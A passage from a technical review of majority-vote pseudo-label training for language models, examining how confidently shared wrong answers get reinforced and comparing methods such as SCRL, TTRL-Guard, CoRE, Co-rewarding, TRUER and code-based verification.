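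Training seems to have brought the model up to the accuracy of its original vote and no further. Under the argument for permanence, we would expect this if the model locks into its initial majority answer on each question. In mathematics, trained models often exceed their original vote, presumably because what they learn on one problem helps with others. A question about a reaction mechanism and one about a star's spectrum may have too little in common for learning on one to help with the other. The match between the trained model's accuracy and that of its original vote could also be a coincidence, since neither source followed the same questions through both voting and training.

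If questions do lock in this way, average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on many questions. Bahuguna found that voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, even though it raised both models' average accuracy. Many of these losses are necessarily small, because accuracy on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time can fall by only five percentage points. But on the worst question for Qwen, voting lowered accuracy by 47 points, so the model had been right almost half the time and its vote was almost always wrong.

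| Subject | Questions | Qwen2.5-7B: share made worse by voting | Llama-3-8B: share made worse by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 93 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Physics | 86 | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| Biology | 19 | 36.8% | 42.1% |

Chemistry has the worst results for both models, but Bahuguna considers the numbers too small to support an explanation of the differences between subjects. There were only 19 biology questions, too few to show much about that subject.

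This kind of training sometimes works on science questions. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on majority votes for physics, chemistry and biology questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, as it did on mathematics, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B eventually collapsed into a single output. The model's earlier training again seems to have mattered at least as much as the subject.

### Code

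Programs rarely match word for word, so a vote on code has to compare what they do. A system can run each program on the same test inputs and count two as agreeing if their outputs match. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) reports significant gains from this kind of vote, both when choosing among finished programs and when training on the result.

Programs with different bugs usually give different outputs on at least one input, so in this respect they resemble open numerical answers more than multiple-choice ones. The comparison fails when programs are based on the same misreading of the task. If a problem asks for the numbers between 3 and 7, and most of the programs wrongly include both ends, they will agree on every input, so adding more test inputs won't reveal the mistake.

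For this reason, *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) treats agreement between programs as a noisy signal. Its method lowers the probability of the programs with the least agreement and does not directly reinforce those with the most. It remains unclear how often ordinary majority-vote training entrenches a misreading of the task.

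Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, provide better evidence on whether training on wrong majority answers in mathematics damages a model's coding. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on other subjects.

| Test | Before training | After majority-vote training | After gold training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 79.8% | 82.6% |
| AMC | 20.9% | 49.1% | 54.2% |
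| LiveCode (writing programs) | 23.4% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| CRUX (reasoning about programs) | 54.8% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 52.9% | 56.9% | 57.1% |

When trained on majority votes rather than gold labels, the model scored a few points lower in mathematics but almost the same in the other subjects. Any errors the training reinforced therefore had little average effect outside mathematics, at least for this model.

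### Popular false beliefs

Questions on which people often make the same mistake are a likely source of systematic misconceptions. The available evidence is about voting and repeated sampling, and no study appears to have used majority-vote reward to train a model on a benchmark of misconceptions.

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because they hold a false belief. Its answers are free text, so counting identical answers can't reliably find the majority. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) instead compares numerical representations of the responses and chooses one that is typical of the largest group. As the number of responses grew, the method's score rose from 0.866 to 0.891 on GSM8K and from 0.331 to 0.378 on the MATH benchmark, but fell from 0.445 to 0.436 on TruthfulQA. Extra responses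 helped correct chance mistakes in mathematics but could not correct wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

A related weakness appears when a wrong option is better known than the right one, much as a person might name Sydney as the capital of Australia. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on four datasets and varied how the options were chosen. In one arrangement, 66% of the selections were popular but wrong. When models erred in that arrangement on questions whose answers they otherwise knew, they picked a more popular option 99.8% of the time.

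This comes close to a systematic misconception, because the same preference for the familiar option favours a particular wrong answer on each of many questions. The result also shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still choose wrongly because of the options it is given. A majority-vote reward would reinforce this preference, although the experiment involved no training.

A large model's responses can also agree strongly on a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Ding found that when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's responses to a GPQA-Diamond question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPQA tests expert knowledge rather than popular beliefs, so a question can produce a confident, repeated error without involving a well-known myth.

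If training on TruthfulQA worked as it seems to on GPQA, the model's average score would barely change, because voting barely changes it. But the model's false answers would become nearly unanimous, which the average score would not show.

### Wrong answers that many models share

Comparing models helps show whether their errors have a common cause, such as a misleading question or similar training data, because random errors should differ from one model to the next.

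*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote's lower accuracy is weaker evidence of shared errors than the 87% figure, because adding weak models can make a vote less accurate than the best model even if their errors are unrelated.

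Similar patterns appear on general benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed substantially more often. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for pairs of accurate models. Accurate models may agree more because they fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option. The answer key could also be wrong for some of those questions, and the models' shared answer correct.

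Yes-or-no questions need more care, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether each of 300 writing systems has each of ten features, and all four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, or 5.7%. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared mistakes, which is barely better than guessing. A common cause is much more likely, though it may only be that some scripts are obscure.

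The evidence from forecasting is the hardest to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. But unexpected events would also affect human forecasters, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

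None of these comparisons tests whether an error recurs across a class of questions, which would make its updates add up during training. They do suggest that many concentrated errors have causes beyond the quirks of one model. Larger models may also make these errors. In 2025, Tan and colleagues drew 15 responses per question and counted the questions on which every response gave the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that such errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. If improvement mainly removes scattered mistakes, a growing share of a strong model's remaining errors will be the kind that a majority vote rewards.

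## Whether a wrong majority can be noticed and corrected without labels

No rule that uses only the votes can always tell a wrong majority from a right one. Suppose 24 of 32 responses agree on each of two questions, and the 24 are right about one and wrong about the other. The rule has the same input for both questions, so it must treat them the same way. Following the majority rewards the error, and overruling it rejects a correct answer. Skipping both questions avoids rewarding the error but also loses a correct label.

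A rule that uses only the votes can still help on average. If narrow majorities are wrong more often than wide ones, training only on wide majorities makes the labels more accurate. Correcting a wide but wrong majority requires other information that differs between right and wrong answers. The model's confidence, for example, helps only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

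Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy made a similar argument about human crowds in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017). Most of the people they asked thought that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina and that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The majority was right about Columbia but wrong about Philadelphia, since Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg. The voters' confidence did not reliably distinguish the correct majority from the wrong one either.

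Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, each person votes and also predicts how others will vote. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 65% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 90% of others to agree. The 35% who say no mostly know that the capital is Harrisburg but realise that Philadelphia is more famous, so they expect 70% of others to say yes. The average prediction is then 83% for yes and 17% for no. "No" gets 35% of the votes, about twice its predicted share, so it wins despite being the minority answer. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, people who know that it is expect many others not to know, so "yes" gets more votes than predicted and wins.

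The rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, medical images and art prices. It works when the people who know the right answer expect others to get it wrong.

One could apply the rule to a language model by showing it each of its responses and asking how often other responses would give the same answer. But the responses all come from one set of weights, so they differ only in their reasoning, whereas people differ in what they know. When shown a response that works out that the ball costs 5 cents, the model might well predict that many others will give 10 cents, because that mistake is famous. But it probably would not predict the popular wrong answer to an obscure chemistry question, even when shown a correct response. No study appears to have used the rule as a training reward.

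### Training only on clear majorities

A simpler precaution is to reward the majority answer only when it has a clear lead, similar to the confidence thresholds used in image classification. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines this with penalties for unlikely answers in a method called SCRL.

1. The majority answer becomes a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the responses and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points.
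2. An answer becomes a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the responses and the model was at least as uncertain as its average for that question when it wrote them. The method measures uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
3. A response with the positive label earns its answer's share of the vote. A response with a negative label earns its share minus 0.125, which is always below zero. A small adjustment favours responses that the model wrote with less uncertainty.

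The table applies these rules to the two groups of ten responses from the earlier comparison of concentrated and scattered errors.

| | Concentrated group | Scattered group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A, the wrong majority answer | 50% | 20% |
| A's lead over the next answer | 20 points | 10 points |
| Positive label | A | None |
| Share of the correct answer | 30% | 10% |
| Negative label for the correct answer | No | Only if the model was uncertain |

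SCRL therefore still rewards the concentrated error. Even in the scattered group, A's responses could have a positive advantage without a positive label if the model wrote them with little uncertainty, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average.

SCRL helped most on hard questions, where votes tend to be spread across many answers. With 32 responses per vote, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025 with SCRL and 16.8% with TTRL, but the two methods were almost level on MATH-500. The average gain over five benchmarks was 7.7 points, but only 2.8 points without Minerva, a set of science-based mathematics problems on which TTRL became unstable.

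On Minerva, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues suggest that SCRL did worse because the model's answers were so scattered that few qualified for a positive label. They did not test SCRL separately on questions with a concentrated wrong majority.

Shen and colleagues tested several filters of this kind on 92,160 saved responses from a training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 to measure how many wrong rewards get through. Requiring a lead of ten votes out of 32 removed 75% of the rewards for wrong answers and 6% of those for correct ones. Requiring at least 24 votes removed 88% of the rewards for wrong answers and 23% of those for correct ones. The remaining 12% of wrong rewards went to answers with at least three quarters of the vote, so no reasonable threshold would have caught them. The stricter filter also cut the number of groups that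 gave any training signal by more than half.

### Using the history of the vote

A majority answer that has recently changed may deserve less trust than one that has always won. Lin and colleagues built this idea into TTRL-Guard, which tries to act during the extinction window, the early period when a correct answer can still win the vote. For each question, it calculates the share of the last five votes in which the majority answer changed. If this flip rate is above 30%, the method treats the question as contested.

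- It gives the question less weight in the update.
- It gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the responses.

If the majority answer to a contested question later averages more than half of the responses, the method skips updates on that question 70% of the time.

In the concentrated group of ten, three responses give the correct answer, so they would receive the small reward if the majority had been changing. A second wrong answer with three responses would receive the same reward.

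Lin and colleagues' formula strengthens updates as the flip rate falls, although they describe the method as weakening them. One factor in the update weight is 1 minus half the flip rate, so it rises to 1 as the vote settles. Updates are therefore weakest while the vote is still changing, when the correct answer has its best chance. In Hwang and colleagues' model of a race between two answers, smaller steps also make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

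TTRL-Guard never treats a question as contested if the same wrong answer wins every vote from the start. If that answer's share stays above 60%, the method lowers the question's weight by 15% at most five times and otherwise trains on the wrong answer as usual. It could help when a right and a wrong answer get similar numbers of votes, but would barely affect a systematic misconception.

| Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
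|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.7% |

The Llama gain is partly due to the weak TTRL baseline in Lin and colleagues' runs. TTRL-Guard scored 57.3% on MATH-500, below the 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues reported for plain TTRL with the same model.

TTRL-Guard seems to prevent damage more than it corrects mistakes. It reduced the share of MATH-500 problems on which Llama got much worse, from 60.2% to 28.0%. But Llama learned less than 1% of all the problems, or about 3 for every 100 on which it got much worse. Among the problems that stayed mostly wrong, the average change in accuracy was zero under all seven methods that Lin and colleagues compared.

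### Confidence and similar reasoning

Two answers with the same number of votes may differ in how confidently the model wrote them and in how similar their supporting arguments are. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) used both differences to let a minority answer win.

1. A program links every pair of responses that have the same final answer. A link is stronger if the two responses share more of their wording and if the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens in both.
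2. All responses start with equal weight. The program repeatedly shifts weight towards responses with strong links to other heavily weighted ones, until one answer holds nearly all the weight.
3. That answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each response with this answer earns more reward the more its reasoning resembles that of the winning group, and responses with other answers earn nothing. Questions with a more tightly linked winning group count more in the update.

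Larger groups have an advantage because they start with more total weight. If n correct responses have links of strength c, and a larger number m of wrong ones have links of strength d, the correct answer wins only if

c > d × (m − 1)/(n − 1).

With eight correct responses against 24 wrong ones, the correct group's links must be about 3.3 times as strong as the wrong group's. Similar wording alone cannot produce that difference. In Mehrish and Vascon's settings, links based only on wording range from 0.55 to 1, so one group's links can be at most 1.8 times as strong as another's.

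Correcting a wrong majority therefore depends mostly on the model's confidence. If the model's average log-probability per token is 0.31 higher for the correct responses, the required ratio falls from 3.3 to about 0.95, and the eight responses can win. But if the model is more confident in the wrong responses by the same amount, the ratio rises to about 11. The method can also replace a correct majority with a wrong minority that the model wrote more confidently.

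Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, and TTRL raised it by 20.4. The difference was larger in some cases. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 77.0% on MATH-500 with CoRE and 71.7% with TTRL. On GPQA-Diamond, where having four options makes concentrated errors more likely, the seven models averaged 30.4% with CoRE and 29.2% with TTRL. Weighting votes by confidence, without the links, did slightly better at 31.5%.

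Mehrish and Vascon also looked at individual labels for 128 level 4 MATH problems. CoRE corrected ten of the wrong majority answers, about 29% of them, and replaced four correct ones with wrong answers. In most of the corrected cases, the majority consisted of empty or endlessly repetitive responses, so CoRE was filtering out broken output rather than overcoming a plausible mistake.

Only one of these recoveries required both wording and confidence. The question gave two angles of a triangle, 40° and 35°, and asked for an angle formed by a line parallel to one side. Fourteen of 64 responses answered 35°, using just one of the angles, and eight correctly added the two to get 75°. Majority voting, wording alone and confidence alone all selected 35°, while CoRE selected 75°.

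This is the kind of error that matters for entrenchment, but the wrong answer had only 22% of the responses and a small lead. A systematic misconception would be harder to overturn. Responses that make the same mistake tend to use similar reasoning, and the model may write them with high confidence, in which case both signals would favour the wrong answer.

### Asking the question in different words

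If a mistake depends on how a question is phrased, the model may answer a reworded version correctly. In the first version of Co-rewarding, Zhang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite each training question without changing its mathematics. The model in training answered each version eight times. The majority answer to each version then served as the label for responses to the other.

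Adding rewritten questions also gives the model more training data. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues trained another model on both versions of each question, using each version's own majority answer.

| Test accuracy after training on MATH | Majority vote, original questions | Majority vote, both versions | Co-rewarding | Gold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
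| Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | 49.1% | 49.7% | 51.2% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 46.8% | 48.0% | 50.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 20.5% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 22.1% |

Swapping the labels added one to two points beyond the effect of the extra questions. For Llama, Co-rewarding did better than training on gold labels, so more accurate labels can't fully explain its gains. The benefit also depended on the training set. On DAPO, another set of about 14,000 questions, this version of Co-rewarding still collapsed, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored no higher on MATH-500 than with ordinary majority voting.

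Rewording a question would not remove a misconception about the mathematics itself. A model that adds successive percentage changes will probably make the same mistake about a town's population as about a price, so its answers to both versions will produce the same wrong label. Rewording is more promising for errors that depend on familiar names or a misleading phrase. Zhang and colleagues designed Co-rewarding to prevent general collapse and did not report how many concentrated wrong majorities it corrected.

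A second version takes labels from a teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's past weights. This version stayed stable on both collections, and on DAPO it raised Qwen3-8B-Base's AMC score to 54.4%, compared with 50.0% for majority voting. A slow teacher can keep new errors from spreading quickly into the labels, but it starts with the same systematic errors as the model.

### Training a model to check answers

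Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, so a model may be able to reject a wrong answer that it often gives. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model to both solve problems and check solutions. According to Shen and colleagues, the majority answers provide examples of right and wrong solutions for training the checker, which then decides which pseudo-labels to keep. Lin and colleagues found that CoVerRL's average score over four benchmarks was higher than TTRL's by 3.5 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.0 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 on Qwen3-4B.

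The weakness of this approach is that it trains the checker to treat wrong majority answers as correct. If the model often mistakenly adds successive percentage changes, the checker learns to accept this method. Correct solutions to other problems could still teach it to reject the error, but the labels on the affected questions would train it to accept the error.

Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in TRUER by training the checker on gold labels for a separate set of questions. They gave extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, because popularity is misleading in these cases. The checker receives a question and one solution, writes a short justification and gives a score from 0 to 9. It stays fixed after this training.

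When the main model trains on new questions, the checker first scores a response with the majority answer. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the label. If it is lower, the checker scores the second most common answer, and if that also fails, no response to the question gets a reward.

TRUER trains its main model on questions without gold labels, but unlike TTRL, it uses labels to develop its checker. In the MATH-500 experiments, for example, the researchers set aside 130 of the 500 questions, with their answers, for this purpose.

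Checking answers also takes extra computation, so Shen and colleagues let some ordinary majority-vote runs continue until they had used about as much GPU time as TRUER. This comparison leaves out the GPU time used to train the checker.

| Accuracy of a single response | Majority vote | Majority vote, extended | TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 56.1% | 59.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2% | 23.8% | 24.8% |
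| Qwen3-4B, AMC 2023 | 79.7% | 78.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 49.5% | 47.5% | 60.2% |

For three of the five, longer training closed most of the gap. The Llama run is the most informative about concentrated errors, because Shen and colleagues' earlier audit found that nearly half of its positive rewards went to wrong answers. TRUER cut rewards for wrong answers from 14,571 to 1,085. After training, the model produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 75% of the questions, compared with 50% under majority voting. The checker had seen only MATH questions, so what it learned carried over to another benchmark. This is the best evidence that a checker can stop wrong majorities from taking over, but it comes from one run on 40 questions, and the model remained far below the 88.2% from gold training.

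TRUER rejected wrong answers much more often than it found the right ones. In the MATH-500 run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checker removed 357 wrong labels and replaced only 48 with correct ones. It also withheld 99 correct labels. The second-place answers it accepted were right 48 times and wrong 25 times.

Correcting a wrong majority depends heavily on having a correct alternative to reward, as one question shows. It asked for the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but the majority answer was 3. The checker rejected 3 and rewarded the answer 1 three times, after which 1 became the majority answer. By the end, 24 of 32 responses were right, while the model trained on majority votes answered 3 every time. Shen and colleagues chose this example because the difference was so large.

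In the other case, the model had to sum the roots of an equation, and the majority answer was zero. The checker rejected zero on all eight visits to the question. A few responses gave the correct answer, 2/1005, but it tied with other answers, and the rules did not allow the checker to choose between them. The model never received a reward for the correct answer, and none of its 32 final responses was correct.

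The checker also needs knowledge that the main model lacks. Shen and colleagues tried checkers without special training, which need no gold labels on the separate questions. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on AIME 2024 with an untrained checker of its own size, it reached 19.0%, below the 20.2% from plain majority voting. An untrained 4-billion-parameter checker raised the result to 23.0%, and training that checker raised it to 24.8%. The hardware differed between some of these runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

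A misconception could survive TRUER if the checker shares it and the separate questions never expose it. On AMC responses from a model trained by majority vote, an untrained 4-billion-parameter checker accepted 52% of the wrong answers it examined. Training the checker on gold labels reduced this to 18%, but raised the share of correct answers it failed to accept from 5% to 10%.

### Checking answers with code

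A program can supply evidence that does not come from the model's own judgment. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) added this evidence to the vote. A small language model translates each response's calculations into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, the response counts as several votes instead of one. Five votes worked best in their tests.

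In the concentrated group of ten, A has five votes and the correct answer has three. If the program confirms one correct response and none of the A responses, the correct answer wins by seven votes to five. If the program also confirms A's responses, A keeps its lead.

The method did better than TTRL in all 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Part of the AIME gain came from having a language model check each response, since accuracy still reached 18.3% when the checker could not run code. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checked its own responses, accuracy was 16.7%, so most of the gain depended on a separate model trained for coding.

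Running code can catch an arithmetic error, but it may miss an error in how the model set up the problem. For example, a response might add two successive rises of 10% and get 20%. A program that follows this reasoning calculates 10 + 10 and confirms the answer. The checker also sees the question, so it could calculate 1.1 × 1.1 and find the mistake, but then it would be solving the problem again rather than checking the response's calculations. Liao and colleagues did not measure how often the checker did this. Their 1.5-billion-parameter coding checker was right only about 73% of the time, and they found that discarding every unconfirmed response was less reliable than giving confirmed ones extra votes.

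Their test on logic puzzles comes closer to testing concentrated errors. Each puzzle has two characters, and each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. This leaves only four possible answers, so wrong responses can't scatter widely. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the version with verification raised it to 78.5%.

The puzzle test used Z3 instead of Python. Z3 is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In Liao and colleagues' example, one character says the other is a knave, and the other says they are of different types. The checker writes both statements as conditions, and Z3 finds that the first character is a knave and the second a knight. Because the conditions come from the puzzle, Z3 can solve it without using the response's reasoning. The check would therefore catch a misconception about the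 logic unless the checker also misread the puzzle. This makes the large gain good evidence for independent checking, but a tool that can solve every question supplies something very close to a gold label.

He and colleagues explored a similar advantage without a separate solver, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution may require trying many combinations, but checking one takes only a few steps of arithmetic, so a model that judges its own attempts, known as self-verification, can be better at checking solutions than at finding them. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that rewards based on self-verification can avoid the limits of rewarding agreement or confidence.

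A model that makes the same calculation error when solving and checking could still approve its own wrong answer. A calculator would remove that risk, because any expression that follows the rules and reaches the target is correct. The percentage problems have no such test, because checking whether a total rise of 20% is right requires knowing how percentage changes combine.
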